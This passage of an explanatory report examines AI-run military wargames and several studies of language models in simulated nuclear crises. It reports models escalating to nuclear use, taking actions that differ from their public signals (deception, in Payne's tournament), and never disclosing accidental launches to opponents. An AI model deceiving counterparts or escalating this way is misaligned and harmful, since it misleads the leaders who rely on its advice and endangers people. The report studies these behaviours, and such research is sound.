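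A standard formula shows how quickly extra runs lose their value. Suppose each run's error has variance σ², and a share ρ of that variance comes from mistakes that all the runs have in common, such as a wrong assumption about the enemy. When analysts average n runs, the individual errors shrink but the common mistake stays the same size. The variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the runs were fully independent, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of runs. So the n runs carry as much information as

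n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two runs. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 runs are worth 1,000 / 200.8, or about five.

| Runs | Worth at correlation 0 | At 0.01 | At 0.05 | At 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

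At a correlation of 0.2 between runs, the first 20 runs provide most of the information that any number of runs could. If 1,000 peaceful runs provide as much information as about five independent ones, the highest plausible rate of nuclear use rises from 0.3 per cent to roughly 45 per cent.

The 0.2 is only an illustration, and analysts can't work out the real figure by studying the runs, because a mistake shared by all the runs doesn't make them disagree. The analysts would need other simulations, preferably by teams that made their assumptions separately. Suppose five teams each do 20 runs, with a correlation of 0.2 within each team's runs and none between teams. Those 100 runs give as much information as about 21 independent ones, whereas 100 runs by one team would give as much as fewer than five. But if all five teams leave out fire, their errors are correlated, and adding a sixth team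 that also leaves it out won't help.

A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. In his paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues, Hanley cites a rule of thumb that a computer combat model's error is the typical error of one variable multiplied by the square root of the number of variables. By that rule, a model with 5,000 variables, each off by about 10 per cent, would be accurate only to within a factor of about seven. The rule is too pessimistic for a program that simply adds up thousands of unrelated quantities, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. But they may not cancel when one result feeds into the next, as when the number of surviving missiles determines how many cities they hit, which determines how many people starve. The inputs can also be badly wrong. Hanley mentions comparisons in which exercise data differed from combat data by factors of three,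 five, seven or more.

Some people trust computer models more than wargames because a model always produces the same output from the same inputs. Hanley objects that no two baseball games have ever been identical and no war has ever repeated itself. Repeated results prove that a program works consistently, which is useful to know, but not that it resembles a war.

### Validation without a war

Validating a simulation means checking its results against real cases that its designers did not use to build it. Weather forecasters can do this every day, but nobody can do it for a war between nuclear powers. Wargamers often mean something else by validity. Downes-Martin's group used a working definition that requires the sponsor's objectives to suit a game and drive its design, play to follow the design, the reporting to be honest and the sponsor to accept the game as valid. A game could meet all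 these conditions and still be wrong about the enemy. Hanley's stricter test is whether the simulated world represents the right actors, choices, information and consequences.

Analysts can test some of the inputs separately. They can compare a missile's assumed reliability with test flights, or an assumed warning time with how long radars and staffs take in drills. These checks are worth doing, but analysts cannot test the most important inputs, such as whether a president would retaliate after losing three cities.

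Conventional wars can partly check wargame results. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reviews eight years of RAND's games, mostly about defending the Baltic states. Russian forces had done better in the games than they did in Ukraine. The war in Ukraine is not a fair test of a game about NATO in the Baltic, but some assumptions about Russian competence would have been the same in both. Overestimating Russian strength would make NATO more cautious, while the same error in Moscow would make an invasion look easier.

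*A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared RAND's games about future forces with what later happened. It attributed the differences to unforeseen changes in policy and technology, too few choices in the games, and the assumption that countries could build and retire weapons faster than was realistic. Better designers could have offered more choices and set realistic schedules, but they could hardly have foreseen the changes in policy and technology, which are the kind of thing that Schelling said nobody could list.

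Even without a real case for comparison, analysts can test how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions. They can change the doubtful assumptions one at a time, then several together, and report which changes reverse the result. If a simulated attack succeeds only when the enemy takes more than 15 minutes to respond, a leader knows that the whole case for attacking depends on that figure and can ask where it came from. If the attack fails under every assumption anyone proposes, the conclusion that it would fail is more reliable, although every version of the simulation may omit the same factor.

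The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about a simulation's accuracy. Suppose a historian counts ten serious crises between nuclear powers, none of which led to nuclear use. By the same arithmetic as before, the rate of nuclear use in such crises could be anything up to about 26 per cent. A simulation of similar crises in which 95 per cent of runs go nuclear does not fit that record, so either its scenario is much more dangerous than the historical ones or its players are more aggressive than real leaders have been. But the record cannot show whether a simulation that puts the risk at 1 per cent is more accurate than one that puts it at 20 per cent, and that difference would matter greatly to a leader deciding whether to risk a war.

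## How do AI-run simulations work, and who uses them?

In the 1980s RAND built a nuclear wargame that could run without human players. Automated decision-makers called "Sams" acted for the United States and others called "Ivans" acted for the Soviet Union, according to Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*. Both followed rules that programmers had written in advance. A language model doesn't need such rules, because it can respond to any situation that can be described in words. The designers' assumptions still shape the results, but they are now contained in instructions and questions written in ordinary English. A leader who reads only the results may never see them.

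### One turn of a simulated crisis

The instructions given to the language model are easiest to inspect in Snow Globe, a free program from IQT Labs, part of a non-profit company that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a Snow Globe game in which two invented Central Asian countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, want the same province. The designers write a description of the crisis and a short persona for each country's leader, and a language model plays both leaders.

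Changing the leader's goal in the persona can greatly change the result. In Hogan and Brennen's game, a dovish leader of Azuristan must avoid war "at all costs" and preserve the country's sovereignty if possible, while a hawkish leader must preserve its sovereignty "even if it requires starting a war". They ran the game 20 times with each of three pairings. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times when only Crimsonia had a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. The increase from one to four could easily be due to chance, but the increase from four to 14 probably isn't.

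The designers told the simulated hawks that starting a war was acceptable, and more wars followed. Hogan and Brennen treat this as a test of realism, since a leader's outlook ought to affect what happens, though they warn against trusting the exact frequencies. The result may show only that the model follows instructions, whereas a real hawk might still back down when the other side mobilised.

The software then asks each leader for a move by sending the language model the leader's persona, the record of the game so far and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model writes a plan in prose, without seeing the other leader's plan. A team can also make a move. The software then collects an answer from each adviser and has a designated leader merge them. The umpire receives only the merged answer, so any dissent the leader leaves out doesn't affect the game.

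Some designers make the model choose from a menu instead. Hogan and Brennen cite earlier simulations that allowed seven or 27 kinds of move. Menus make runs easy to count and compare, but the choice of options affects how aggressive the players look. If five of seven moves are hostile, a player that picks at random will be hostile about 71 per cent of the time. Free text avoids this, but someone has to decide afterwards whether, for example, a blockade with no shots fired counts as armed conflict.

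Next, a language model acting as umpire decides the outcome. It is instructed to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month", or whatever period suits the game. Hogan and Brennen add the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to produce riots, terrorist attacks and other events that no leader ordered.

These are instructions for telling a story, and they don't make the model calculate how many missiles would survive an attack. A cohesive story may also be tidier than a real war. The umpire sometimes invents plans that the players never stated. Hogan and Brennen call this hallucination and argue that the game depends on it, because writing a plausible outcome also requires invention. That is reasonable for a brainstorming tool, but it is a bigger problem for anyone estimating the odds of a war, who can't easily tell a useful invention from a mistake.

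The software adds the outcome to the record, which the players read at the start of the next turn. The record is their only memory of the game, so designers decide what each player knows. They can give everyone the same record, or give each side a separate, incomplete one so that sides can keep secrets.

Even when the two leaders have separate records, a single language model playing both may interpret its own hints more accurately than a foreign government would, because it writes and reads all the threats. Two copies of one model have much more in common than the two American teams that misread each other in Proud Prophet.

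The model's output varies at random, so each run is different. Snow Globe can complete an exercise about an AI accident in under a minute, whereas a small group of people would need 20 minutes or more. Afterwards, a user can ask the umpire narrow questions about the game, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer, or broad ones, such as "What lesson can we learn from this scenario?"

Few people will read the transcripts of 1,000 runs. Most will rely on a summary, which another model can write. Suppose that 720 of 1,000 simulated invasions capture an island, 230 fail and 50 end in a nuclear exchange. The summary could accurately give a success rate of 72 per cent. But if the attacker's losses in a nuclear exchange are 100 times the value of the island, its average result is a loss of more than four times the island's value, even if it loses nothing in the failed invasions. The person who chooses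 whether the model reports the success rate or the average outcome therefore largely decides what the leader will conclude.

### Different jobs for AI

Designers can give some of these steps to AI and leave the rest to people.

| AI's job | Example | Public status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | SAGE, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Testing with former senior Pentagon officials began in August 2025 |
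| Adjudicator | Snow Globe, IQT Labs | Free to download since April 2024 |
| Scenario writer | US Army War College's teaching game | In development |
| Opponent | Strategy Robot's agent, for the US Marine Corps | Tournament planned for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 |
| Analyst | MAGE, US Air Force | Trial in a large Navy wargame, reported in November 2026 |

SAGE, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, lets one person play a wargame without assembling a team. In SAGE's simplest form, AI models take some or all of the seats at a meeting of the US National Security Council, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025). They can also play the user's staff, foreign governments, enemy leaders or the umpire. With AI in every role, SAGE can run hundreds of games in days. James Miller, a former under secretary of defense who works at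 the laboratory, admitted that this mode "loves to go off the rails", but thought even the crazier outcomes could be worth thinking about.

His colleague Andrew Mara said the aim was to find strange outcomes and recurring patterns for people to examine, not "the answer". The patterns warrant more caution than the strange outcomes because a pattern may reflect only a tendency of the model.

In GenWar, from the same laboratory, the user describes a battle in plain English, and a language model turns the description into inputs for AFSIM. AFSIM, an older kind of program that the American military widely uses to model combat, then calculates the result. Specialists often need a month or more to set up an AFSIM scenario by hand, whereas GenWar takes minutes.

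AFSIM also rejects impossible inputs, such as Mara's example of the language model landing 16 aircraft on the moon. This is an advantage over an umpire that only produces a narrative. But an enemy surrendering after the first strike is physically possible, so a user could still get a careful calculation of a very unlikely war.

At the US Army War College, language models write detailed scenarios for a wargame in which students practice planning campaigns. War Room (2026) traces the idea to "free Kriegsspiel", the form of the Prussian game that relied on umpires' judgment. The students still make the decisions, but players can mistake a scenario's assumptions for findings, as British officers did in 1905. A language model could repeat one mistaken assumption in every scenario that a class plays.

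An AI opponent tries to win, whereas an AI player usually imitates a particular leader or state. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes an online tournament in which the Marine Corps invited military personnel, civilian officials and contractors to fight an AI opponent in battles involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The opponent, built by the company Strategy Robot, uses game theory to generate and compare courses of action, and adapts as the battle develops. Players can discuss their performance afterwards with a language model.

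A planner who loses to such an AI opponent learns that the plan may have a weakness, unless the AI won by exploiting a software error. Neither a win nor a loss shows what a Chinese admiral would do, because the admiral might be less skilful or more cautious than the AI, or have orders that rule out the best move.

The Naval War College tried AI as an analyst in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, with more than 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. Analysts loaded game data into MAGE, a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, kept its findings separate from their own, and then compared the two. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that AI tools can have trouble identifying why a particular decision mattered, combining different kinds of information, and separating important events from minor ones in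 a large battle.

A good summary depends on those skills. The Navy's analysts could check MAGE's findings because they had followed the game themselves, but nobody could follow thousands of automated runs. The new tools also needed more computers, experts, staff and space. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to shape a game around its software, for example by setting the length of a turn to match a model's run time.

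### Adoption in late 2026

The best-documented military programme is the US Air Force's WarMatrix, which connects databases, combat models such as AFSIM, language models and a program that generates courses of action. The Air Force first used it in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026, with more than 150 participants. They played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated war (U.S. Air Force, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, 2026).

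A traditional Air Force wargame takes 12 to 18 months, according to the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a set of slides from August 2026. WarMatrix reportedly cuts the time to develop wargames and war plans by 70 to 80 per cent, but the slides give no method for the figure. This saving is consistent with the Navy's experience in Global 21, because a game can take less time to prepare and still need more people and equipment to run.

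The Air Force planned to release the first version of WarMatrix in winter 2026 and the second in spring 2027. Code Metal, a software company, won an $80 million contract to modernise WarMatrix and add AI to it, according to *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* (Fore, 2026). Air Force Times reported that in late 2025 the Air Force was also looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 30-day war would take just over four minutes to simulate.

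On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's Studies and Analysis office, said the Air Force planned to use the same AI tools for both the American and the enemy side in its wargames. He suggested building personas of commanders to represent the fog of war, Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports. (Niewood called the technology "SI", for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

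David Deptula, a retired general, said at the same event that simulated decision-making could be especially useful for China, because China has not recently fought a major war that Americans could observe. Niewood agreed and added that adversaries may think differently from Americans. But without a recent war to study, the Air Force also has little evidence to check a simulated Chinese commander against. If the same tools simulate both sides, a mistaken assumption about how commanders behave could affect both.

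The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. The system uses several AI agents to criticise a war plan, each from the viewpoint of a different part of the military, and they point out weaknesses that human planners missed. Scale AI received the prototype contract, with Anduril providing software and Microsoft a language model, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of the system in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

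Ender's Foundry is one of seven priority projects that the Pentagon announced in January 2026. Its purpose is to speed up AI-enabled simulation to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI, according to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the seven projects' first demonstrations and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

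The January strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, which makes simulation results harder to compare over time. If a simulated invasion fails in most runs in March and succeeds in most runs in June, the military balance may have changed, or the Pentagon may have installed a new model. Analysts would have to rerun the March scenario on both models to find out which.

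Other parts of the American military have smaller projects. The Army has tested COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool meant to reduce hours or days of work to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The U.S. Naval War College (2026) announced in June that two officers studying there had spent more than 300 hours writing a classified AI tool that estimates whether a military course of action is likely to succeed. It compares the two sides' capabilities and limitations, so its estimates are about military victory. On 29 and 30 September the college held what it called the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

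All these programmes are American, and Pentagon announcements reveal little about what other countries do. However, defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI adversary in a November 2025 crisis game run by George Mason University's National Security Institute. The AI played the hostile state and chose actions to fit that state's strategic aims, institutions and escalation thresholds. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the game, which was a university project, not a NATO programme.

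### Planning, targeting and advice to leaders

Most of these systems help staffs plan or officers train, rather than helping a head of government decide whether to fight. The most senior people named as recipients of results from these programmes are the Secretary and the Chief of Staff of the Air Force, who do not decide whether the country goes to war. They received findings from the March wargame about future concepts, capabilities and force design.

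The published accounts contain no evidence that a president or prime minister has used an AI-run simulation to decide whether to start or escalate a war. This is only weak evidence that none has, because governments would keep such advice secret. SAGE's design comes closest to this use, since it can simulate the meeting at which a president would hear the options. Miller has also recommended using wargames during a crisis to work out the next move. By August 2025, parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for versions of the laboratory's tools that could use highly classified data about adversaries.

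The 2026 American campaign against Iran shows the difference between using AI to choose targets and using it for strategic advice. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A government with excellent targeting software could still be wrong about whether to fight, because a ranked list only helps commanders decide what to strike first. It doesn't include an estimate of whether Iran would give in or widen the war, or a comparison of the likely result with a settlement.

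AI could also influence a leader's view of a war without any official simulation. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) says that about 1.5 million Pentagon workers use GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, and that officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress. An aide could also ask a chatbot to cut a 200-page wargame report to one page for a president. The chatbot's summary would then determine which findings the president saw, even if people had played and judged every move of the game.

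## What do AI models do in simulated nuclear crises?

In 2026 one study found that AI players used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Another found that models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers, and a third found that several models launched almost every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took part in all three, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference. A leader who hears one of these numbers needs to know how the simulation behind it was designed.

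### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of eight invented countries, all played by the same language model. On each simulated day, a country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. After 14 days, the researchers scored how far the countries had escalated. They tested five models this way and told each one that its actions would have real-world consequences.

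All five models escalated to some degree, and most did so even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The simulated countries entered arms races, and in rare cases one used a nuclear weapon. The escalation came in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. But nobody had given the same scenarios to people, so the study could not show whether the models were more aggressive than human players.

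In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison using the game about AI weapons that Schneider's group designed. An American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the president, and the game gives them no nuclear option. In the second of two moves, a new AI weapon misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese crews. The researchers had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams. They also had three OpenAI models play 80 games in each configuration. In each of these games, one model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary team members.

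GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer ones were also more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Other researchers often oversimplify these results by citing the study as showing that models are more aggressive than people.

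The simulated discussions were poor, marked by what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In Hogan and Brennen's simulations, however, hawkish leaders started more wars than dovish ones, possibly because Hogan and Brennen gave their leaders different goals, whereas Lamparth's team changed only their personalities.

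### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) studied longer crises in which each side could build a reputation and then exploit it. (Payne, a professor at King's College London, is not the Keith Payne who co-wrote "Victory Is Possible".) GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads, and State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

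In each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the crisis and of both sides' credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards.

The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder with 30 rungs, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw only descriptions of the rungs, but the software gave each one a number. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration counted as 125, a limited nuclear strike as 450, a threat to destroy major cities as 850 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

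After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs. A large enough lead won the game outright. Payne also added accidents. Once a side was on the nuclear rungs, each of its moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of landing one to three rungs higher than it had chosen, and only that side knew the extra escalation was unintended.

The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two).

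| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row is misleading about GPT-5.2 because both of its all-out wars were accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of several battlefield nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that Payne's accidents could only make a move more aggressive. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and Payne's totals include their effects. This is a fair objection to the totals, but the models also chose many nuclear strikes themselves.

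The models' actions often differed from their signals. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at the low end of Payne's escalation scale, but between 200 and 500 they went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. Payne told Axios he was surprised by how easily the models "grasped the potential of deception" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

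The instructions prompted each model to consider disclosing when a move had been accidental, but no model ever told its opponent. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. In a real crisis, a government would have strong reasons to explain an accidental launch at once, so this is one of the more worrying results if anyone ever lets a model draft messages to an enemy.

### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

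Published accounts disagree about what the 95 per cent figure refers to. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling, but on the same page Payne applies it to tactical nuclear use. Axios reported it as nuclear use. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give it for both, and attribute the signalling to "at least one side".

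In the 21 games in Payne's paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 (95 per cent), and at least one side did so in all 21. At least one side reached the level of tactical use in 20 games (also 95 per cent). In the game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

The press was right that Payne reported near-universal nuclear use, but he defined "use" broadly. He counted every action at 450 or above, including the threat against cities at 850 and the final warning at 950, neither of which involves detonating a weapon. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to use one, then nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

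Nuclear use looks more common when counted by game than by choice. According to the LessWrong critic, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or a higher level of escalation in at most 11 per cent of its actions. But an average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, 96 per cent of games would reach it at least once.

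Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. Axios reported that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers all 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, most of which were alerts or threats. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives a rate of 18 per cent in the text but 14 per cent (four of 28 cases) in an appendix. Payne's conclusion is plausible, but a reader would also need to know how often players de-escalated after a conventional attack, because 25 per cent might be the usual rate in this game.

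### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 played very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. In the nine games without one, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models, and it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances. In the 12 games with a deadline, it reached that level in every appearance and won six of its eight games against the other models. Claude's record fell from six wins out of six without a deadline to two out of six with one, partly because it kept predicting that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

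Payne suspects that training explains GPT-5.2's restraint. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. He thinks this gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, though the prospect of certain defeat could push the model past it. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The older experiment by Rivera and colleagues gives the idea some support, because the one model without such training escalated more than the others.

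Payne concedes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, players were told that the side striking first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they were told that the enemy meant to overthrow their government and that they had to consider all options. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those sentences as much as to the deadline. Payne says that GPT-5.2 still de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline. That is better evidence that the deadline mattered, but he doesn't say how many such rounds there were.

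The clearest example is a contest over mining rights, in which nobody's survival was at stake. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win the whole concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

That was sensible play, because the game ended before the other side could retaliate. Real crises also have deadlines, such as ultimatums and the approach of winter, but a president who used a nuclear weapon to win a mining concession would have to deal with the aftermath. The deadline games therefore show that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on its circumstances, so results from testing a model in one kind of scenario may not hold in another. They are much weaker evidence about whether a real country would gain from using nuclear weapons under a deadline.

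### Why no model conceded

Eight of the 30 rungs were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may make surrender harder for a model to learn than escalation, or that the models treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

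The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A side that chose a lower rung than its opponent lost territory, and territory decided the winner. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would lead to allies defecting or terminal decline. Payne's models could have inferred from a few turns that restraint lost territory.

In Fearon's account of war, the harm that fighting does to both sides creates room for a deal. In Payne's games, nuclear strikes destroyed military forces, but deaths and ruined cities did not count against the winner's score. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement existed that both sides would prefer to fighting on. Human players who cared only about winning the game would also have had little reason to concede.

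Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, often after threatening to destroy cities. These win rates don't show whether a nuclear war is winnable in the strict sense, because each win was a military victory on a scale that left out nearly everything a country would lose.

Payne says 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all the findings with statistical confidence. He also expected newer versions to replace the three models he tested soon, and all three were out of date by December 2026.

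### Changing the settings, the question and the language

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model's tendency to escalate is fixed or changes with small adjustments. They reran the peaceful scenario of Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model that had little safety training. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its wording is, and also tried adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

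| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to weigh its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of academic research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions, which were already rare, fell from about six over ten runs to zero. If those six were concentrated in one or two runs, the drop could be luck.

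Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since a user with no technical training can control the problem. Their experiment shows that the problem is easy to reduce in one weak model. But a user could presumably raise the score as easily as lower it, and nobody knows which score best matches how real governments behave. An aide could make a simulated enemy look reasonable or unreasonable with one sentence that the president would never see.

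Replacing the game with a single question produced much larger changes. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a real country in 76 short crisis scenarios written by experts. The models had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order. They collected about 380,000 answers across these scenarios and others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

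Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Across all models, 31 per cent of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real differences in doctrine, since a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed by hand mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The difference could also mean that an American simulation of a North Korean leader starts with a stereotype.

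The answers were unstable. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once could report a nuclear threat as the model's advice when asking again would have produced a milder answer.

The third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), had the most extreme results. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over an imaginary resource. The country's leaders expected to win, a launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians. Touchent tested which models would still not recommend a launch, and whether that depended on the language of the instructions.

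Four models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version and every language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective. When its side was already winning and the strike was unnecessary, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was losing badly, running the simulation in Japanese instead of English made little difference.

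The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English instructions for the unnecessary strike and told it to write its analysis in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs. When told to write its analysis in English, it launched in 93 per cent. Surprisingly, it had launched in only 40 per cent when it was not told which language to use. The instruction to write in English therefore raised the launch rate about as much as switching from English to Japanese lowered it.

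GPT-5.2's results from the three studies show how much the set-up matters.

| Set-up | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne, no deadline | Play up to 40 turns against a nuclear power | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Be ahead when time runs out | 100% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
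| Touchent | Make the last move against a defenceless enemy | 93 to 100% of answers |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since Payne's figures count whole games and include some threats. Even so, no single number could describe how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

### Simulations that stayed limited

Leo Keay, a researcher who builds on the work at King's College London, gave his AI players more realistic material. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, his article for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and a wider war that also involves Russia in 2035. He supplied the model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint before each decision. He repeated this hundreds of times under varying conditions.

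The models tended to use nuclear weapons when one side was about to lose the conventional campaign, well before its survival as a state was in doubt. Nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military targets. Decisive victory was rare, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining under severe damage. Keay says that in his exercises with human players, nuclear use was also most plausible at the point of conventional defeat.

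Victory was rare in these simulations, which is a reason for a leader not to start a war. But a leader already losing a war might notice that nuclear use usually stayed limited and conclude that a few nuclear strikes would be a tolerable risk. In the Proud Prophet war game, however, where people made the decisions, limited strikes grew into an all-out attack.

Keay's article names no model and gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how often he means by "usually". The agreement with his human exercises is also only limited support, because he gave the model insights from wargames to read. If those insights described players using nuclear weapons when they were losing, the model may have repeated what it read.

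League and Dawson's players also mostly avoided nuclear weapons until the designers told Red to settle the border dispute on its own terms. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals. They also wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's players had to choose from a list. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference kept their early games calm.

### Competing explanations of the escalation

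Panda and Reddie blame the texts the models learned from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing they would use them. Officials usually express their doubts in private, so those doubts would be mostly missing from a model's training data.

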